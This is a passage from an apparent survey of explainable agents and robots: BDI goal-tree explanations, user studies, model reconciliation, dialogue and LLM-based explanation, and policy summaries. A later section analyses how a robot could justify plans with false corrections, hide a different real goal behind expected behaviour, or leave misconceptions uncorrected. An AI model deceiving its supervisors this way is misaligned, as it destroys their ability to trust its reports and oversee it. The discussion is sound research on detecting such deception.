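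*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) represents each plan as *π = (τ, γ, β)*, where *τ* is the event that triggers the plan, *γ* is the condition under which it applies and *β* is its list of steps, some of which may be smaller plans. When the trigger occurs, the robot checks whether its beliefs *B* satisfy the condition (*B ⊨ γ*). If they do, it adopts the plan as an intention.

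Suppose the hospital robot's plan for taking the long corridor has the condition "the short corridor is blocked". If the nurse asks why it went that way, the program can look up the condition and display it. The robot would not have adopted the plan without that belief, so the explanation gives a real cause of its choice.

Some causes of a BDI agent's actions are not stored as beliefs or goals. Many BDI languages try rules in the order the programmer wrote them. If the rule for rescuing people comes before the rule for fighting fires, the agent will rescue people first, even though no stored belief or goal gives rescue priority. For the agent to explain that choice, the programmer has to write the priority down separately.

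### From a goal tree to an answer

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, worked on virtual characters for training, such as the simulated crew members around a trainee fire officer. Trainees learn little from such a simulation if they can't tell why the others act as they do. The method uses the same goal tree to produce a character's behaviour and to explain it:

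1. While the character acts, the program logs each action along with the character's beliefs and goals at that moment.
2. When the trainee asks about an action, the program finds it in the goal tree.
3. The program selects one or two items near the action, such as the goal directly above it (the parent goal), the belief that allowed it (the enabling belief) or the step that follows it.
4. The program puts the selected items into a sentence.

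A small tree for a firefighting agent might look like this:

- Handle the incident
  - Put out the fire, *if the agent believes that the house is burning*
    - Connect the hose to the hydrant, *if it believes that the hydrant works*
    - Then spray the fire
  - Save the victim, *if it believes that someone is inside*
    - Enter the house
    - Then carry the victim out

If the trainee asks "Why did you connect the hose?", the tree gives three different answers:

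- **Parent goal:** "I wanted to put out the fire."
- **Enabling belief:** "I believed that the hydrant was working."
- **Next step:** "I was going to spray the fire."

All three explanations are true of the program, but they are not equally useful. If the hydrant is dry, only the second shows the trainee what went wrong. An explanation from further up the tree, "I wanted to handle the incident", applies equally well to every action, so the trainee learns almost nothing from it.

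Explanations can also mislead when the agent is interrupted. Suppose the agent connects the hose, sees someone at a window and abandons the hose to rescue her. "I wanted to put out the fire" still correctly explains why the agent connected the hose, but it may leave the trainee thinking that the agent never noticed the victim.

The answers also depend on how the designer structured the tree. Harbers and colleagues show that moving an action to a different branch can change an agent's explanation without changing its behaviour. In another of their examples, a designer groups cycling and driving under the goal "go to the shop", and the agent then explains that it cycled to the shop because it wanted to go to the shop. In such cases, they recommend using the goal one level higher, here "buy ingredients". A BDI explanation can therefore be faithful to the program while its wording depends a good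 deal on the labels the designer chose.

### What people count as a reason

The psychologist Bertram Malle divides the reasons people give for their actions into desires, beliefs and valuings, which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022), a summary of a 2021 journal article by the same team, builds on these three types. In its running example, a visiting academic called Jo needs coffee. He can get poor, free coffee from a kitchen if he has a staff card, decent coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good coffee from a shop if he has money. If he walks to the shop, his reasons include a desire for coffee, a belief that Ann is out, and a valuing, which is his preference for good coffee over bad.

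Malle also describes explanations that go beyond Jo's reasons. The causal history of a reason explains where it came from. For example, Jo wanted coffee because he had slept badly. An enabling factor, such as the shop's large sign, explains how he managed to do what he intended. A goal tree usually contains neither. For example, it can show that an agent ranks quality above price, but not that a programmer set this ranking to please a customer.

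In 2017 de Graaf and Malle proposed that robots should explain their intentional actions as people do, with reasons phrased in terms of beliefs and desires. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf add that a robot would need to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents. They also note that robots perceive the world differently from people. A robot whose map lists a trolley as "obstacle 14" has to describe the trolley so that a nurse can tell which object it means.

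Winikoff and colleagues turned Malle's scheme into an algorithm. For each choice leading to the action, it collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference among the remaining options. Suppose Jo buys coffee at a shop when he could also have used a staff card to get it from the kitchen, but could not get it from Ann because she was out. The explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. The algorithm can also add the goal, later steps that the action prepared for, and failed attempts. If Jo sets off for Ann's office and finds that she has left, the explanation for going to the shop includes his failed attempt to get coffee from her.

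### Which answers people prefer

For Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010), in *Do You Get It?*, the question was whether the best answer depends on the kind of action. They built a virtual cook that made pancakes and recruited 30 people who knew how to make them. Each person rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. Ten people saw only parent goals, ten saw only enabling beliefs and ten saw only next steps. Harbers and colleagues give the average usefulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

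| Place of the action in the tree | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, all necessary, in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One of several alternatives | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One of several steps in a fixed order | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Parent goals did best overall, but no type of explanation scored very highly. When participants could choose freely from the tree, they picked 1.7 items on average, often a goal and a belief together. In their slides on the study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, the researchers concluded that explaining each action seemed to require at least one element besides its parent goal.

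Harbers and colleagues found a different pattern among 20 people with no experience of firefighting. Participants chose the most useful explanation for each of 16 actions by a leading firefighter. They chose enabling beliefs 85% of the time for actions that were one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time for actions that applied only under certain conditions. Eight navy instructors who judged a similar scenario tended to prefer goals. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers can guess a goal more easily than a belief, and that experts may not realise this. The studies also differed in their tasks and measures, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference in preferences. Harbers and colleagues generally advise giving both the belief and the goal directly above the action.

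Explanations that combined a goal with a belief did poorly when Winikoff and colleagues tested them against valuings. The researchers described Jo's situation to 109 people on Mechanical Turk, showed each person one of his three possible choices and asked them to rank five explanations. People preferred two of the five. One combined a valuing with beliefs ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"), and the other made a specific comparison ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). The goal-and-belief explanation ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room") ranked below both. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people preferred explanations that combined valuings, beliefs and desires, and including a valuing was the strongest predictor of a high rank. They did not favour explanations that mentioned later steps.

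Jo was choosing among reasonable alternatives, so it makes sense that people wanted to hear about his preferences. When a robot does something that looks wrong, they may want to hear about the obstacle instead. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot that behaves unexpectedly. For example, when asked to put used cups in the dishwasher, it goes to the dishwasher before collecting any, because it can't open the door with its hands full. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for long lists of beliefs, 3.34 for long lists of intentions and 1.59 for the high-level goal alone. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3.

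These results suggest that an explanation should give listeners the reason they don't already know. For example, the kitchen user set the goal herself, so she learns nothing from hearing it again. This fits Miller's finding that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents an algorithm that explains why an agent did one thing instead of another. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card and makes coffee in the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including Ann's absence and the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. When asked "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program drops everything the two options have in common. The answer then has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using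 that to borrowing one. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant even as the full answers grew beyond ten parts.

Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and Winikoff analysed the responses of 104 participants. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given the full one.

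Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given people more reasons to disagree with. The drop in confidence was a loss only because the systems in the study were trustworthy, and it would be welcome if an agent were making mistakes. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it didn't help anyone wondering why the agent flipped it at that moment.

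In all these studies, people reported what they liked, trusted or felt they understood. None included a simulation test, so the studies are better evidence about how to phrase an explanation than about whether it gives people a correct picture of the agent.

### Showing goals and reasons before anyone asks

A supervisor in charge of several robots may not have time to ask each one "why?". The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Sado and colleagues describe as an extension of the BDI framework, sets out what a screen should show such a person as the work goes on. It has three levels, shown here for the hospital robot:

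| Level | What the screen shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and intended action | "Taking blood sample to the laboratory by the long corridor." |
| 2 | Reasoning and the constraints behind the action | "Short corridor blocked. Sample due by noon." |
| 3 | Expected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Arrival at 11:50. One chance in five of missing noon, because the lift may be busy." |

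The BDI methods described so far mostly provide the second level. The third level adds what the nurse needs to decide whether to carry the sample herself, because a robot can report its goal and beliefs correctly and still be unlikely to arrive on time.

Sado and colleagues cite evidence that transparency improved the task performance of human-robot teams, and Wang and colleagues cite a virtual search-and-rescue experiment in which well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. Neither result shows which level of information helped. In the income-prediction study in the previous section, participants followed even misleading accuracy figures, which suggests that, for trust, the third level can be valuable but also risky.

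More information also takes longer to read. A supervisor watching ten robots at all three levels has thirty items to follow, and Winikoff's results give some reason to think that fuller explanations can do worse than shorter ones. Wang and colleagues propose limiting explanations with a list of the actions that a user expects to follow each other. The robot explains an action only if it isn't on the list, then adds it. This would spare the nurse a daily explanation for the same detour, but it assumes she understood and remembers the first one.

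### Letting a language model do the phrasing

A symbolic record can be accurate but tedious to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite such a record. Their robot worked with a person to inspect trays of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives, leaving a case to the person when it was unsure. For each of 18 runs, the researchers recorded the time taken, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot was unsure, which they called the "cost".

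They stored these facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. For each measure, the program found the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs. It labelled a run "typical" if all three measures fell within these ranges, and "atypical" otherwise. It then retrieved the stored differences between two runs as a long chain of statements. Finally, a 20-billion-parameter language model rewrote the chain, with instructions to shorten and simplify it while keeping the meaning.

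Across 153 pairs of runs, rewriting shortened the most detailed accounts from an average of 1,789 words to 132, or from about 12 minutes to 55 seconds at a slow speaking pace. A standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. One rewrite, however, was 941 words long and harder to read than the original.

The evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning is weaker. The researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, leaving out very common words. This measure would score "Plan X is shorter than plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than plan X" as identical because they contain the same words. It would be better to check each claim in the rewrite against the stored facts, which the ontology makes possible. The researchers also didn't ask users whether the rewrites helped.

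The system explains how two runs differed, but not why the robot made its choices. "Run X was faster and typical" is a useful report for a supervisor, but it contains no goal or belief that led to an action. A language model could rephrase the output of a goal-tree algorithm in the same way. The algorithm would then supply the reasons and the model would only word them, though a mistake in the wording could still give the user a false reason.

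### When the agent has no beliefs to quote

An agent that learned by trial and error may not store beliefs such as "the hydrant works", but a second program can still produce sentences like that to explain its actions. Ehsan and colleagues built one for an agent that played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. According to Sado and colleagues, the researchers asked people to explain their moves aloud while playing, then trained a neural network on these explanations and the corresponding game states and actions. When the agent plays, the network produces the kind of explanation a person might have given for the same move.

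These sentences are rationalisations, because the agent's policy picks the move and the second network only generates an explanation for it. The approach is based on the idea that people also communicate well by stating plausible motives, even if those motives don't match what happened in their brains. But someone who says she is waiting for a lorry to pass has usually given you some idea of what she will do next, and you can question her about it. The Frogger network's explanations don't affect the frog's next move, and Sado and colleagues point out that users can't question them.

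A defender of this approach can reply that beliefs and goals are worth attributing to an agent whenever they predict its behaviour, which is the view behind Dennett's intentional stance. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, on this view, two people who attribute exactly the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions about it, even if only one of them thinks the states are real. On this account, the frog's lack of stored beliefs doesn't matter in itself.

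Researchers can test this reply. Suppose the frog waits at the kerb and the network generates "I'm waiting for the lorry to pass." A user would conclude that the frog would cross if there were no lorry, so the researchers could remove the lorry and restart from the same position. If the frog crosses, the explanation has helped the user predict its behaviour. If it still waits, perhaps because it learned to pause at that spot, the explanation fails by the defender's own standard. The firefighting agent passes the equivalent test by design, since it can't connect the hose unless it believes the hydrant works.

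The Frogger network receives the move before it generates an explanation, so it could well produce a sensible-sounding motive for a fatal jump. If an explanation can be adjusted to fit any move after the fact, it can't be used to predict moves. A fair test would have to tell users what the agent supposedly believes and wants before showing them what it does.

People can also attribute more to a robot than any explanation has suggested. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots like this arguably have no beliefs about other people's minds. Those participants were also less willing to accept what they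 considered unfair offers from the robot. Users who see Pepper this way might expect it to be more suspicious of the same person next time, but it probably would not be.

Another approach is to infer an agent's goals from what it does. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, notes that existing methods often assume an agent has a single goal or several independent ones. Many agents have to trade goals off against each other. If a delivery robot takes a detour that both saves battery and avoids a crowd, either goal explains the detour equally well. To find out which goal matters to the robot, someone would have to test it where the quieter route uses more battery.

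## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's beliefs

A robot can report its beliefs and goals accurately and still leave a nurse puzzled, because she judges its route by what she believes about the building. "I wanted to reach the ward by noon" doesn't help if she wrongly thinks a shorter corridor is open. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy" and proposed model reconciliation instead. The agent identifies the user's beliefs that make its plan look wrong and corrects them until the plan looks best to the user too.

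### The formal problem

A planning model *M* contains the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (what must hold before the agent can take it) and effects. *C(π, M)* is the cost of plan *π* in that model, or infinity if the plan fails to reach the goal. *C\*(M)* is the lowest cost of any plan in *M*.

The agent plans in its own model, *M^R*. The user judges the plan in *M^H*, which is what she takes the agent's model to be. The agent's plan *π\** is the cheapest in *M^R* but may not be the cheapest in *M^H*. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M^H* into a new model *M̂* in which

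*C(π\*, M̂) − C\*(M̂) < C(π\*, M^H) − C\*(M^H)*

Each side of the inequality is a gap: how much more the agent's plan seems to cost than the best plan the user can think of. Every correction must also agree with *M^R*, so the agent can only tell the user things that its own model contains. Chakraborti and colleagues then define three further conditions:

- **Completeness:** the gap falls to zero, so the user can find no better plan.
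- **Minimality:** no smaller set of corrections is complete.
- **Monotonicity:** the gap stays at zero whatever else the user later learns about the agent's model.

### The smallest set of corrections

Suppose the hospital robot takes route B, which costs 9. The nurse expects it to take route A, which she thinks costs 5, or failing that, route C, which she thinks costs 7. She is wrong about three things: A is blocked, the ramp on C is too steep for the robot, and the robot's gripper is weaker than she thinks, though strong enough for today's parcel.

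| What the robot tells her | Route she then expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A (5) | 4 |
| A is blocked | C (7) | 2 |
| C's ramp is too steep | A (5) | 4 |
| The gripper is weak | A (5) | 4 |
| A is blocked, the gripper is weak | C (7) | 2 |
| C's ramp is too steep, the gripper is weak | A (5) | 4 |
| A is blocked, C's ramp is too steep | B (9) | 0 |
| All three | B (9) | 0 |

The smallest complete explanation consists of the first two facts. If the robot mentions only the blockage, the nurse will wonder why it didn't take C, and if it mentions only the ramp, she will still expect it to take A.

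The search starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, running a planner each time to see which plan is now optimal. Among sets of the same size, it first tries corrections that concern the agent's plan or the plan the user would expect. Here it would try the correction about the blockage on A before the one about the ramp on C, because the nurse has no reason to think about C until A is ruled out.

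Two simpler methods avoid the search. The robot could list every difference between the models, which would work but would also mention the gripper. Or it could list only the differences that concern actions in its own plan. Since lifting the parcel is part of the plan and driving along A or C is not, the nurse would then hear only about the gripper.

The search can be slow because *n* differences give 2*ⁿ* possible sets of corrections, or 1,024 for ten differences. In one of the 2017 tests, a block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The search also shortens some explanations more than others. In simulated rover problems with ten differences, one or two corrections were enough, but logistics problems with five differences needed four or all five. A faster, approximate test found only three corrections in two of the problems that needed five,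 so its explanations were incomplete.

### When a later fact undoes an explanation

An explanation that is complete now can fail later. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The user thinks that moving needs no preparation, so tucking the arm seems unnecessary. Telling the user that the robot must tuck its arm before it moves is enough to justify that step.

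Later the user learns that the torso must also be lowered before the robot moves. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the robot now seems to have left out a step. A monotonic explanation would have given her two facts at the start: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. It is one fact longer than the minimal explanation and doesn't include the minimal explanation's fact.

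The search for a monotonic explanation works backwards from the robot's model. It looks for the largest set of facts such that the plan would still look best to the user, whichever of them the user didn't know. In the hospital example, the two facts about the routes already form a monotonic explanation, because nothing the nurse learns about the gripper could make route A or C an option again.

### Choosing the plan the user expects

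The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the nurse expects. This is explicable planning. The agent looks for a plan that reaches the goal in its own model and is as close as possible to the cheapest in the user's:

*C(π, M^H) ≈ C\*(M^H)*

As described, the hospital robot can't do this, because A is blocked. Suppose it could squeeze past the obstruction on A at a true cost of 15 and creep up the ramp on C at a true cost of 11. It could then take B at a cost of 9 and give two corrections, take C at 11 and give one, or take A at 15 and give none. Giving fewer corrections would therefore mean taking a route that uses more time or battery.

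That can be a good trade-off when the nurse is busy and the detour is short. But she will still believe that A is clear, and may get stuck when she pushes a bed down it herself.

### How people used the corrections

The first test with people was a follow-up study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), set in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside has the map from before the disaster.

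In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal complete ones. People therefore seem to produce minimal explanations when they have a reason to be brief, rather than by default. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

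In the second study, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was the best plan or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the plan correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

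The study also measured the trade-off between explaining a plan and conforming to expectations. The robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. Participants still asked for an explanation of the fully explicable plans about a third of the time, although their own map showed no better route.

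These results show that people can use map corrections to judge a plan. They are weaker evidence that the corrections helped people understand the robot, since participants judged plans they were shown and never had to predict the next one. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because the robot's map was always right and every plan could be carried out. The researchers had also given participants their maps, so the robot's model of their beliefs was exact.

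### When the agent doesn't know what the user believes

A hospital robot has no direct access to the nurse's beliefs. If it wrongly assumes that she has heard about the blockage on A, it will mention only the ramp on C, and she will still expect it to take A. The 2017 paper acknowledges that an agent would have to learn the user's model, but assumes for simplicity that this model is available and written in the same planning language as the agent's own.

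*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and replaces the single explanation with a conversation. The user asks about a decision, and the agent answers with an argument, which is a minimal, consistent set of facts that implies the decision. Either side can then reply with a counterargument. The nurse might object that the porters cleared corridor A at eight, and the robot might answer that its camera recorded a bed there at nine. The robot doesn't need to know her beliefs in advance because her objections reveal the relevant ones.

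The conversation ends when the user makes a move called "understand". Vasileiou and colleagues chose this word over "agree" because she may understand the robot's reasons and still think them poor. Understanding is a sensible aim for a supervisor, who sometimes ought to disagree. But the move only shows that she has no more questions or objections, and a nurse who has never thought about ramps won't ask about them.

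### When the agent is the one in error

Model reconciliation, as first defined, only moves the user's beliefs towards the agent's. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a trolley, it will tell a nurse who rightly thinks the corridor is clear that a trolley is in the way.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, treat both sides as possibly ill-informed. The robot has a policy *π^R* and a prediction of the human's policy, *π^R(H)*. The human likewise has a policy *π^H* and a prediction of the robot's, *π^H(R)*. The two exchange explanations in order to minimise

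*d(π^H(R), π^R) + d(π^R(H), π^H)*

where *d* measures how far a prediction is from the real policy. They are finished when both distances are small.

This is closer to a simulation test than the 2017 definition is, because the user has to be able to predict the robot. It still doesn't guarantee that either of them is right about the world. If a nurse and the robot both think an open corridor is blocked, they can predict each other perfectly while taking the long way round. Moorman and colleagues propose a dinner-party experiment that would measure the accuracy of their beliefs separately, but both sides would start with incomplete beliefs rather than false ones.

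Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system in which the user can correct a mistaken robot. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model picks out the action and object in the question and compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

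1. If the object isn't in the robot's database, the robot explains that it doesn't know such objects.
2. If the action is available after all, it says so.
3. If the robot hasn't located the object in the current scene, it says that it can't see one.
4. If the action is blocked, it names the missing precondition, such as a closed microwave door. If the action appears nowhere in its records, it explains that it hasn't been trained to do it.

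The user can then contradict the explanation. If she replies that the microwave is open, the system changes the robot's record. If she insists that a mug is on the table, the system checks the camera image again, and the robot may then suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the mug to its records and asks her to steer the arm towards it. The user can't fill gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way, such as an action it never learned.

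The researchers tested the language-model components on 40 recorded or staged episodes, each run three times. The system was right in 100% of cases about objects missing from the robot's picture of the scene, 78.8% of cases about missing preconditions and 78.1% of cases where it had to suggest a remedy. Many of the errors came from labels. For example, the kitchen cabinet was stored under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the model sometimes took this to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the precondition score to 92.4%. The language model was fairly small, so a stronger one might well make fewer mistakes.

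No users took part in this evaluation, so it doesn't show whether people notice when the robot is wrong. Letting the user overwrite the robot's records also means she can introduce errors. If she thinks the microwave is open when it is closed, the robot will record it as open and may drive a cup into the door. When the two disagree about something either could check, looking again is safer than assuming one of them is right.

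### When the user has the facts but can't work out the plan

The 2017 method also assumes that the user can plan as well as the agent, so once the nurse knows about A and C, she will see that B is best. This is much harder with three hundred routes than with three. A later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), distinguishes a user who has different facts from one who has less computing power. The second user needs help with the reasoning, such as a simplified version of the problem or a direct comparison with the plan she has in mind. The difficulty of this reasoning may partly explain why participants in the 2018 study asked about plans that were already the best on their own maps.

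*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind of help in which 131 people were asked to plan a family's afternoon. There wasn't time for everything, and each activity was worth a set number of points. Participants chose which goals to keep, and a planner checked whether they could all be met. The main task had 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be met but could be if any one were dropped. Cooking dinner and taking the children to an evening match might form one such conflict.

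The explanations showed participants what followed from facts they already had. This isn't model reconciliation, since nobody held a false belief about the family. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. The other 66 could type questions in their own words or click on suggested ones. A language model translated their questions for a conventional program, which computed the conflicts. The language model then put the results into plain English.

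People who used the chat rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier than the template group did. Their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 points out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group. About one person in seven in each group found the best plan. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but keener participants may have both asked more questions and planned better.

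The comparison suggests that fluent conversation made the help feel better without making it much more effective, at least for laypeople on one task. It doesn't suggest that explanations are useless, because both versions delivered the same underlying explanations.

### A false correction can achieve the same agreement

The gap in the formal definition measures only whether the user accepts the plan. Suppose the robot falsely tells the nurse that the doors to the west wing, which A and C both pass through, are locked. She then sees no alternative to B, so the gap is zero. This explanation takes one statement, while the true one takes two. An algorithm that looks for the shortest explanation would therefore choose the false one unless corrections were required to agree with the robot's model.

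Chakraborti and Kambhampati give a similar example in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*. A supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photograph of the swimming pool and wonders why its planned route is so roundabout. An honest explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead justify the route with one false statement, either denying that a door exists or inventing rubble in front of it.

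They also show that the plan needn't be good. If the only aim is to find a model in which the user can think of no better plan, the agent's real model is irrelevant. A robot that took B because of a steering fault could justify it with the same story about locked doors.

Lies are harder to compute than true explanations, because the search for a true explanation only has to consider the real differences between the two models. Three differences give eight combinations. If each model contains 20 statements and the agent may assert or deny any of them, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. In practice, this larger search does little to prevent lying, since the agent needs only one convenient falsehood and can start with the route the user expects.

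A robot can mislead its user even when it does only what the user expects. In another version of the story, the robot climbs over the rubble and takes the direct route, so the supervisor sees nothing odd, but its real goal is to relax by the pool. Its behaviour is perfectly explicable because the best plan for that goal looks the same as the best plan for the goal the supervisor gave it.

Some people find useful lies acceptable. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people to consider search-and-rescue scenarios. In one, a single false statement about a blocked door replaced a longer true explanation. Opinion was split across the scenarios, with few people in the middle. Participants judged robots and humans about equally for misleading a human, but were more tolerant when a robot was misled. Support for the false explanation fell when participants learned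 that a human teammate would find out. The researchers compare this with doctors deceiving patients for the patients' own good, which has lost support, and conclude that people would have to consent to such deception in advance.

The same survey included the statement that two parts of the building were not connected. Most people accepted it as an explanation. It was true but not faithful, because the planner hadn't used it and had reasoned about individual obstacles instead.

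Agreement about the plan therefore needs at least two checks. One is whether each correction matches the agent's model, which the 2017 algorithm guarantees. The other is whether the agent's model matches the world, and comparing that model with the user's cannot establish this.

### What the smallest correction leaves out

An explanation can pass all these checks and still leave the user with a dangerous misconception. The nurse has accepted route B, and everything the robot told her is true. The next day she asks it to carry an 8-kilogram box of saline. She thinks its gripper can hold 10 kilograms, but it can hold only 4. The robot had this difference on its list but left it out of the explanation because it didn't affect the route.

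Asking for a monotonic explanation wouldn't have helped. Monotonicity only ensures that the user will still agree with one plan after learning more, and learning about the gripper could never change that agreement. The requirement that keeps an explanation short and relevant is also why the user doesn't learn about the gripper's limit.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that an agent that minimises its explanations knowingly leaves some of the user's misconceptions in place, and that the user will base later decisions on them. In their view, a designer would have to program other forms of deception deliberately, whereas this omission is part of the standard method. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn more generally that an agent that can model a person's beliefs can also manipulate that person.

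Telling the nurse everything would solve the problem only if the list were short. A better approach might be to require the explanation to be complete for several likely tasks instead of one. If the robot knows that it will carry both parcels and saline this week, the smallest set of corrections that explains its behaviour in both tasks contains all three facts. For the saline, the robot would have to explain why it cannot offer a plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends model reconciliation to such cases, for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as a water level.

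This would make the search longer, and someone would have to decide which tasks are likely. A list made for parcels and saline would still not cover a nurse's request to pull a bed. When a request nobody foresaw arrives, the robot would have to compare it with its own limits and mention the gripper before setting off.

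## Showing selected behaviour so that the user can infer the policy

The methods described so far explain one action or one plan at a time. A nurse who will work with the delivery robot for years also needs to know how it behaves in general, including in situations she hasn't thought to ask about. She could learn this by watching the robot, but she has only a few minutes, and most of the thousands of hours it will run will be uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Few viewers would still be paying attention when the car did something informative.

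A policy summary is a small selection of an agent's behaviour, or a text drawn from it, meant to convey how the agent acts in general. Amir and Amir define the task as choosing *k* clips, each *l* steps long, from recordings of the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists summaries as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. Another is to imitate the policy with a readable model, such as a decision tree, but the imitation may not match the original exactly. Clips avoid that problem because they show what the agent did. However, the viewer has to work out the rule behind the examples, and badly chosen clips can still mislead her.

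### Choosing moments by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS selects moments when a lot depends on what the agent does next. It measures this with the agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between the Q-values of the best and the worst action:

*I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)*

Suppose the hospital robot has four possible actions and meets these three situations (a related method uses the last column):

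| Situation | Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9.0, 8.8, 8.8, 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Junction with one route blocked | 8, 7, 6, 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Bed rolling towards the robot | 7, 6, 4, −5 | 12 | 4 |

The algorithm goes through simulated runs and keeps a list of the most important states so far. If the list has room for two, the algorithm first adds the empty corridor because there is space. It then adds the junction, and later replaces the corridor with the bed. Each clip includes some steps before and after the chosen state to give the viewer context.

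Now suppose the robot meets a second bed, with a gap of 11. The basic algorithm would drop the junction and show two nearly identical encounters with beds. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one already on the list. The second bed would need a larger gap than the first to replace it, which it doesn't have, so the junction stays.

Amir and Amir tested the basic HIGHLIGHTS algorithm with 40 people and three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched five short clips of each of two agents, then chose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips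 were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early on.

In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse version did better than the basic one on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent, so variety seems to have helped by adding a failure to the summary.

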